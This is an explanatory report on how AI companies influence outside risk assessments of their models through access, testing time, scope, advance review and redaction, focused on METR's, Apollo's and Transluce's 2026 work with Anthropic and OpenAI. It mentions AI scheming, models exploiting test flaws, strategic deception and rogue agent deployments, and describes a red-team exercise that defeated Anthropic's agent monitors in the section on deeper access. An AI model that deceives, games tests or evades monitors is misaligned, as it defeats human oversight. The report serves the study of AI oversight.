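# Pressure from assessed parties on the content of AI risk assessments

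## Who assesses AI risk, and where the assessed party can affect the report

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about how much harm an AI system could do and how well the people responsible for it have guarded against that harm. The harms range from help with biological weapons and cyberattacks to a loss of human control over AI systems. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an "evaluation" as a particular test or measurement and an "assessment" as the broader judgement, which may draw on tests, documents and interviews. The company or government being assessed (the assessed party) can try to influence either, but it has more opportunities to influence an assessment, because someone has to decide what the evidence means and how strongly to word the conclusions.

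### The kinds of assessment

Companies write many AI risk assessments about themselves. A developer usually publishes a system card, also called a model report, when it releases a model, listing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. A risk report goes further and argues how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued one in August 2026. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it covers the threat, the models concerned, their capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the overall level of risk for each type of risk, as of 15 July. Because the company is assessing itself, the main concern is what it leaves out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked which details of their chemical and biological tests OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included in three model reports from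 spring 2025, and which they left out.

Outside evaluators run their own tests on a model, review the company's methods, or do both. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Transluce, a research laboratory led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, builds tools to examine how AI systems behave.

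The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable models of their time, often before release. It considers the science too young for a test to certify a system as safe. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. An early member of that institute's staff told Lawfare that its mandate was to advance the science of AI safety through guidelines, research and pre-deployment testing.

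Two other kinds of assessment rely mostly on public material. One ranks companies against each other. For the AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades each developer using published documents and the developer's answers to a questionnaire. The other kind synthesises research. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses the state of the evidence more than the conduct of any one firm. A company can decline to answer a questionnaire, and a government can object to a paragraph in a synthesis, but neither can stop the assessor from reading what is already public.

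### Why assessors need cooperation

For most other outside work, the developer holds the material assessors need. Anyone can buy access to a released model, but the developer keeps unreleased models on its own servers, along with the training records, the incident logs and the systems that monitor how staff use its models. Safety testing therefore depends on companies choosing to work with outsiders, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) put it.

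Access to a model may not be enough to assess it. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. One of the main ways to catch this is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo Research (2026) points out that evaluators see this reasoning only where a developer volunteers it.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses a good deal, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst loss-of-control risks could arise in that period. The risk also depends heavily on the company's procedures, and testing the final model cannot show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every internal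 use.

The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to the idea in September 2026 and compared such evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's stated reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can study that material and report evidence and conclusions to the public. By late November, METR had six staff at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four outside assessors.

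The bank comparison has a weakness: METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no state authority behind it. It has only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic grants and can withdraw. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this criticism and also argues that METR is too small for the job and too close socially to the people it judges, quoting METR's own disclosure of such ties. Disclosing those ties is useful, but it doesn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing access. Apollo Research, which supports and practises embedded evaluation, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

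The terms of an assessment can also reflect the assessor's dependence on the company it assesses. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over the rest. METR stated that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the public report.

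### One assessment from start to finish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful case because METR disclosed a good deal about how the assessment came about. The assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If the speedup is large, models may become dangerous sooner than anyone has planned for.

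An assessed party can first affect a report through the choice of assessor and through payment. METR worked at Anthropic because Anthropic let it in, and Amodei had named METR in September as an example of a suitable evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units by which developers meter model use), which METR mostly spent on data analysis. METR relies largely on donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. A less scrupulous company could look for a lenient assessor, or hint that the next contract depends on a favorable report. The best evidence on how payment affects assessments comes from credit ratings, where borrowers pay the agencies that rate them.

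An assessed party can also influence a report's scope before the assessment begins, by agreeing to some questions and declining others. It can also agree to a less thorough assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked solely from the company's internal version of that report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

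Access was much better in the acceleration study. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. At this stage a company can withhold records, hand them over late, or steer the assessor towards particular employees. The assessor may never find out, because it cannot ask for documents it does not know exist.

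The assessor's choices during the analysis greatly affected the result here. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The main evidence was a company index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible ways of handling the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

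A company may know its own data better than the assessor does and can sincerely argue for one reading of it over another, while the assessor has no agreed rules for deciding between them. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field lacks settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, concluded that the evidence itself should be open to view and that readers should not have to trust opaque judgement.

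The company usually gets to read the draft before publication, so it can point out mistakes and argue for changes. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic's comments on their review led to minor wording changes and an improvement in method, but did not change any of their conclusions. The company often also has the right to have non-public information removed. In the acceleration study, where this right covered any non-public information, METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential material that could help rival developers move faster.

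The assessed company can also control whether a report is published. Anthropic had a veto over publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it. Its October terms for METR's embedded team dropped the veto but kept Anthropic's power to require redactions. For the acceleration study, METR had also secured the right to tell readers what limits it had worked under. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

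The assessed party can respond to a finding by accepting it, disputing it, revising its own documents, or saying nothing. It may also have published its own account before the assessment comes out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared more than two months after the risk report it examined, and until then the public had only Anthropic's side. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor that cooperates with a company can still criticize its report harshly. In May, METR (2026) published its judgement that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

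### Telling correction from pressure

Assessed parties are often right to ask for changes to an assessment, because they know their own systems and some of their secrets deserve protection. A workable test for any change is whether evidence supports it, whether it would also be accepted if it hurt the assessed party, and whether readers can see that it was made.

Suppose a draft reports that a model succeeded in 14 of 20 simulated cyberattacks, and the company produces logs showing that the assessor counted two runs twice. The assessor checks the logs, corrects the figure to 12, looks through the other runs for errors in the opposite direction, and adds a note. This exchange is acceptable by every criterion. Real corrections can lower or raise a model's measured capability. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete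 with a given reliability) at roughly 13 hours, then cut it to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI also asks outside testers to give its models better tools and larger budgets, which tends to raise scores for both dangerous and useful skills. In one UK AISI cyber test that OpenAI cites, ten times the budget improved performance by up to 59%.

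In the second case, the draft explains a jump in a model's ability by describing how the company produced its training data, and the company wants that description removed. The request is reasonable if competitors could use the detail and do not already have it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, accepts redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, provided the process has a time limit. The report should show where text was removed and state whether the conclusion depends on it.

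It is harder to tell whether the company would have cut the same detail from a flattering passage. Readers can only guess from patterns, such as redactions that fall mostly on adverse findings. Anthropic gave a legitimate reason for the cuts to METR's acceleration study, and METR disclosed the cuts, but outsiders cannot check that reason without seeing the removed text.

Suppose the draft refers to "serious weaknesses" in a company's monitoring, and the published version refers to "some weaknesses". The change is unjustified if the company brought no new facts, would never have asked for a stronger word, and left no record of the edit. It could be justified if the assessor had defined "serious" on a scale and the company showed that the weaknesses fell below that level.

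*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. No assessor gave way to pressure here, since Anthropic was writing about itself, and its public statement matched its central estimate. But readers of the public version could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

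## Limits on access, scope and testing time

A company can get a milder report without changing the draft by limiting what the assessor can find. It can allow fewer days of testing, provide fewer versions of the model or agree to a narrower question, and every sentence in the report may still be accurate. These limits are hard to judge from outside because every assessment has some, and many have ordinary causes, such as a launch date or too few staff.

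Time matters most when the behaviour being tested for is rare. Suppose a model tries to get round its safeguards once in every 1,000 long tasks. An assessor with time for 300 tasks has about a one-in-four chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). With 3,000 tasks, the chance rises to 95%. An assessor who ran 300 tasks and saw nothing could truthfully report no evidence of the behaviour, and many readers would be more reassured than they should be. A short test also tends to lower a model's measured capability, because the assessor has less time to learn how to get good work out of it.

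It also matters which version of the model an assessor gets. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and an assessor may get an early one, a nearly finished one or the one that customers will use. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its past evaluations, includes all of these. In May 2025 Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before. It had near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and later that year it could also compare GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier checkpoints. When an assessor tests an early snapshot, readers can't be sure how far the findings apply to the released model, though the Opus 4 result shows that such findings don't necessarily favor the company. Assessors can also decline to draw a conclusion, as Apollo did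 in February 2026 when it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its list gives no reason.

### Hurried tests in 2024 and 2025

An early dispute over testing time arose within OpenAI in spring 2024, as the company prepared to launch GPT-4o. The launch was its first big chance to apply a new protocol for catastrophic risks. Three people told The Washington Post that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

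OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but accepted that the launch had been stressful. An anonymous member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The same person said the team had agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

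The fallback plan is a better answer than the denial. With a substitute ready, an adverse finding need not have delayed OpenAI's launch, so the testers had less reason to fear reporting one. But the plan only helps if a week is long enough to find the problem. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on test results, that there would be limited time to analyse them. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

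Within a year, people were again complaining about short testing times, and this time they included outside testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check o3, its forthcoming reasoning model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had relatively little time. OpenAI denied that safety had suffered and said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That is a fair answer for tests a company repeats on every model, but automation helps less with open-ended probing, where testers look for behaviour that nobody has written a test for yet.

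### What deeper access adds

By mid-2026 OpenAI was giving outside testers more than access to the finished model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to questions METR had asked for its Frontier Risk Report, and a guide to setting the model up as a coding agent.

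All of this still concerned one model near the end of its development. Apollo Research argued in September that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the AI agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because these problems arose much earlier in development.

METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises inside AI companies. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR researcher attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. The researchers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, which gave some idea of what outsiders had been missing.

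The Anthropic exercise was also partly reassuring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher, playing a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private notes. An AI agent would have had to plan them where the monitors could read its planning, and they would have caught it almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. A tester without inside access could hardly have established the weakness or why it mattered less than it seemed.

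For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at four companies. It concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says the breadth and depth of its work let it state this "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than tests of a single model at release. A company that limits access may therefore prevent favourable conclusions as well as adverse ones, and it can't know in advance which fuller access would produce.

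### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 two chief executives promised evaluators more access. Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic as part of a proposal that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI also pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

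"Employee-like" access is a loose standard unless someone specifies which kind of employee the evaluator resembles. An ordinary employee of a large company can't open every file, and what a person can see depends on the job.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The METR staff also got company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

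Anthropic's own risk team is a sensible comparison for METR's access, since both need to see much the same evidence. But if Anthropic keeps something from that team, METR may never see it either.

METR's small staff is another limit, and Anthropic can't remove it by opening more files. Before the October terms came out, Gyges complained that METR was too small because it has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people is a large commitment for an organisation of that size. They could investigate a few questions thoroughly, but they could not follow everything that happens at Anthropic. An assessor with wide access can at least look around before choosing which questions to investigate.

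### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that assessors would get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These could include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. Unlike Anthropic's approach, which defines access by reference to a job, OpenAI's requires somebody to decide what each evaluation needs.

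Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff work on site and examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also review selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member beforehand.

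Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access, but it has some protection against OpenAI quietly refusing its requests. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

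METR's assignment covers a narrower subject but gives it more freedom within that subject. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.) METR can sample checkpoints from the run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and records from the systems that monitored it for misbehaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

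OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. An assessor's freedom to choose what to examine matters because a company can't reliably steer it towards blind spots the company doesn't know about. METR's brief explicitly includes failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

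Goodfire's role is the least like an outside assessment. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less information than an assessment would.

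Apollo's pilot is the most ambitious of the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team would examine models during training, evaluation and internal use to see whether they try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.

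Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the agreements, but he judged that they did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, and had not mentioned the pledge. Mowshowitz read this as an apparent retreat, though he hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access.

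### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks were ongoing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both men. It also quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, who told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not merely talked about it.

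The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, because Meinke was talking about the full scope and Chen about the initial access. OpenAI could have meant to start with a small part of one training run and add more later, while Apollo understood that part to be all it would get. The November plan had two stages, and Apollo planned a first report on training incentives and a second on everything else, so starting with training would fit that plan. But the reply Faisal quotes doesn't describe what access OpenAI intended, so it doesn't show that Meinke was wrong.

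How much the disagreement matters depends on what Apollo set out to test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published in October 2026, argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely. OpenAI's November announcement adopted these claims with slight changes of wording. The table compares what Apollo could test if Meinke's description is right with what it could test using the material OpenAI listed for the first stage. That material included selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and evaluation results, monitoring systems, and behaviour that the monitors had flagged.

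| Claim | With one part of one model's training | With the first-stage access OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | For that part only | Yes, for the selected models, if the records cover all of their training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Hardly, and only if Apollo can test checkpoints from that part | Yes, for the selected models |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | No | Partly: flagged behaviour reveals only the attempts that monitors caught |
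| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Only for reasoning during that part | Mostly, if Apollo can read raw reasoning and test the monitors |

All four are claims that something never happens, or that someone would always notice it. An assessor with narrow access can refute such a claim by finding one clear case of training that rewarded subversion, but can do little to confirm it. If Apollo looked at a single part of training and found no such case, OpenAI could fairly report that, but nobody could fairly conclude that OpenAI's training doesn't reward subversion.

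Limited access weakens the claim about internal use most, because training records do not cover what a model did later, when OpenAI's staff were using it for their own work. Even the access OpenAI announced would leave a gap unless Apollo could also search the records of ordinary use for attempts the monitors had missed.

Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it wrote that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". If Meinke's account is accurate, the access was clearly insufficient to assess at least the claim about internal use. The memo doesn't establish whether his account is accurate, and neither side has published the full agreement in the exchange so far.

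Apollo also has an interest in the dispute, because it wants deeper access. As Chen said, a public complaint during negotiations puts pressure on OpenAI. But the complaint was specific, and OpenAI could easily answer it by listing the models and records it was offering. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

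### The case for limits

Security is probably the best reason companies have to restrict an assessor. Training methods and unreleased models are worth a great deal to thieves, and every outsider with access is one more person they can target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Companies usually address this risk by requiring evaluators to work on company machines and premises, as Anthropic has done with METR and OpenAI is doing with Transluce. Six evaluators working under the same controls as employees add little to the risk that thousands of employees already pose. Security is therefore a good reason to control how evaluators work, but a weaker reason to decide which questions they may ask.

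Assessments also place real demands on staff time. Engineers have to find and explain records, often in the busy weeks before a release, and OpenAI took on four assessors at once. METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, which involved about fifteen interviews, suggests that the burden is manageable. Answering Apollo's questions could take more time, because they cover training, testing and internal use.

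Legal exposure is harder to weigh. Internal logs may contain customers' data, and an evaluator's notes on a failure could be useful to someone suing the company. Confidentiality agreements, such as the one under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, help more with protecting customers' data than with keeping an evaluator's notes out of a lawsuit. A company could reasonably withhold particular customers' records on these grounds, but it would need a different reason to withhold a whole stage of training.

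The remaining argument is that pilots should start small. Anthropic's record supports this. METR had one researcher there for three weeks in early 2026, reviewed several of the company's risk reports, and only then got access for six. Transluce also calls its pilot a first step, and says that it and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access for early 2027, though they have not settled the details. A trial period lets both sides find out which records exist and which controls hinder the assessment.

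But the claims made about a small pilot should not go beyond what it covers. METR has promised a judgement only about the single training run it was assigned at OpenAI, so the narrow scope misleads nobody. OpenAI announced that Apollo would assess whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, and anyone who read only the announcement will have given OpenAI credit for that breadth. If OpenAI meant to begin with one part of one model's training, it could have said so in November. Apollo is partly responsible, since it put its name to the same four claims under terms it considered inadequate.

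Transluce's report may be the first to record refusals request by request. Transluce's six-week assessment period ends in mid-January 2027. Apollo has promised that its two reports will list the questions it could not assess.

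## Advance review and redaction

The public sees only the findings that reach an assessor's published report. Agreements that give an assessor deep access to a company usually let the company read the report before publication (advance review) and have non-public information removed (the redaction right). Assessors accept these rights because few companies would open their records without them.

### From draft to published report

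The assessor starts with a private version that contains all its evidence. Suppose one passage reads: "The company's models are improving faster mainly because its researchers have automated the design of training tasks. By an internal estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given score fell by 60% in four months." The company reads the draft and points out that the right figure is 50%, which the assessor can check against the records. The company also asks the assessor to remove both the explanation, because a rival could copy the method, and the figure, because a rival could use it to work out how far behind it is.

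The two sides then negotiate. The assessor might offer to replace both sentences with "An internal estimate of algorithmic progress supports our conclusion." (Algorithmic progress is improvement from better methods rather than more computing power.) Readers would know what kind of evidence the assessor relied on, but not how strong it was. If the two sides still disagree, the outcome depends on the contract. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, as it can with a dispute over access. In METR's November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact material unilaterally, according to Bot Mutiny.

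The assessor then publishes the shortened text, ideally with a statement of what is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. But METR wrote in November that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information. In the invented example, rivals would learn most of what they wanted to know from a note that the company had removed "details of how it automated the design of training tasks".

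METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 was an easier case. OpenAI effectively had a veto, since its legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it, but the cuts were small. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in a comment on the forum LessWrong: some details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. The longer extracts might have helped readers check how METR interpreted the model's reasoning, but METR's case did not depend on evidence that readers couldn't see.

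### What each agreement lets the company remove

The autumn 2026 agreements differ in what the company can redact and what the assessor gets in return. The Apollo entry draws on the terms Apollo Research published when it announced its OpenAI pilot.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove or block | What protects the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | METR controls its methods and conclusions, and can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depend on them |
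| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Certain sensitive information | Anthropic has no veto over publication and can require only narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information; statements by employees need formal confirmation from the company | OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce has editorial control, can disclose whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and gives the full text to a board committee |

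*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presented the lack of a veto as the main news in Anthropic's October announcement, because it meant the company could not silence its evaluators. A veto matters even when a company never uses it, since an assessor who needs permission to publish has a reason to give way on wording, and readers will not see those concessions. Without a veto, a company can at most redact parts of the report, which leaves gaps that readers can notice. The number of gaps depends on how broad the redaction right is. A right to redact "any non-public information" covers nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company. According to EconoTimes, the October terms cover certain sensitive findings, so METR's embedded team has gained a good deal if Anthropic keeps strictly to them.

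Apollo's protection against redaction of unfavourable findings addresses the worst abuse, but the word "merely" leaves room for argument. Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors missed three of ten simulated attacks. The result is embarrassing but could also help an attacker, so OpenAI could sincerely ask for its removal on security grounds. Apollo could offer to publish the result after OpenAI has fixed the monitors, or to publish the number without the methods of attack.

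The rule on employees' statements exists because an engineer in an interview may be guessing, or may describe one team's practice as if it were the whole company's, and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for every such remark. But candid remarks are a large part of what an assessor gains by working on site. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI doesn't confirm it, Apollo has to find a record of the outage or leave the statement out. Leaving it out involves no redaction, so readers won't know anything is missing unless Apollo reports OpenAI's refusal to confirm it.

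Transluce accepted a restriction that could matter more than either of these. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will publish results only about released models. A company's internal models are often its newest and most capable, so the most worrying behaviour could appear in results that Transluce can't publish. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal models. This is useful because the committee has authority over OpenAI and could act on an adverse finding, but it doesn't tell the public whether there was one.

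### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The redactions in METR's November assessment covered material central to its argument. During eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR had seen far more than outsiders usually do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the material: measurements from pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and from reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

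Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the study Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Because METR had the right to disclose the conditions it worked under, readers at least know that the check was planned and never completed.

METR's headline of "around twice the rate" compared progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and was the judgement of most of its staff on the project. The estimate of 1.9 describes growth in only one index of benchmark scores. METR was less certain about the true rate than the statistical interval around that estimate implies, and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. At those rates, a year of work would now bring as much progress as about sixteen months or three years did in the baseline period.

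The published data include index scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The scores for the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic therefore allowed METR to publish some non-public evidence that strengthened the case that progress had accelerated, which counts against the idea that it cut everything it found awkward.

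Other public evidence points to a smaller speed-up. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models, and it offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Inside information could help to choose between these explanations, and the redactions make that harder.

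METR's table lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below groups the main items roughly by the question they relate to, using descriptions from Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz.

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | The benchmark index, with an estimate of 1.9 and alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9 | Key intermediate measures |
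| What is causing the acceleration? | A guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and a confident statement that faster growth in training compute does not explain it | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Could it continue? | A conclusion that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The public evidence is strongest on speed and weakest on whether the acceleration could continue, which is the question that matters most for planning. Mowshowitz read METR as implying that a stronger argument existed than the one it was allowed to publish. A sceptic need not accept this, and could fairly say that METR's conclusions are firmer than the public evidence supports. Redaction can therefore weaken an adverse finding by removing its best support, even when the finding itself is unchanged.

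Anthropic's reason for the cuts was that the information could help rivals move faster. This reason is stronger here than in most assessments because the subject was acceleration. Rivals could use evidence about which methods sped up Anthropic's research almost as instructions for speeding up their own, and if fast progress is the danger, publishing that evidence would add to it. The argument applies well to details of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks. It applies less well to forecasts, because a rival would learn little from a prediction alone about how to achieve the same result, though the prediction might encourage the rival to race harder.

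METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR therefore had to use its own judgement to interpret the evidence, and it acknowledged that the public must rely on that judgement more than would be ideal.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic's public August risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two, but left out the private version's estimate of how close the speed-up was to two.

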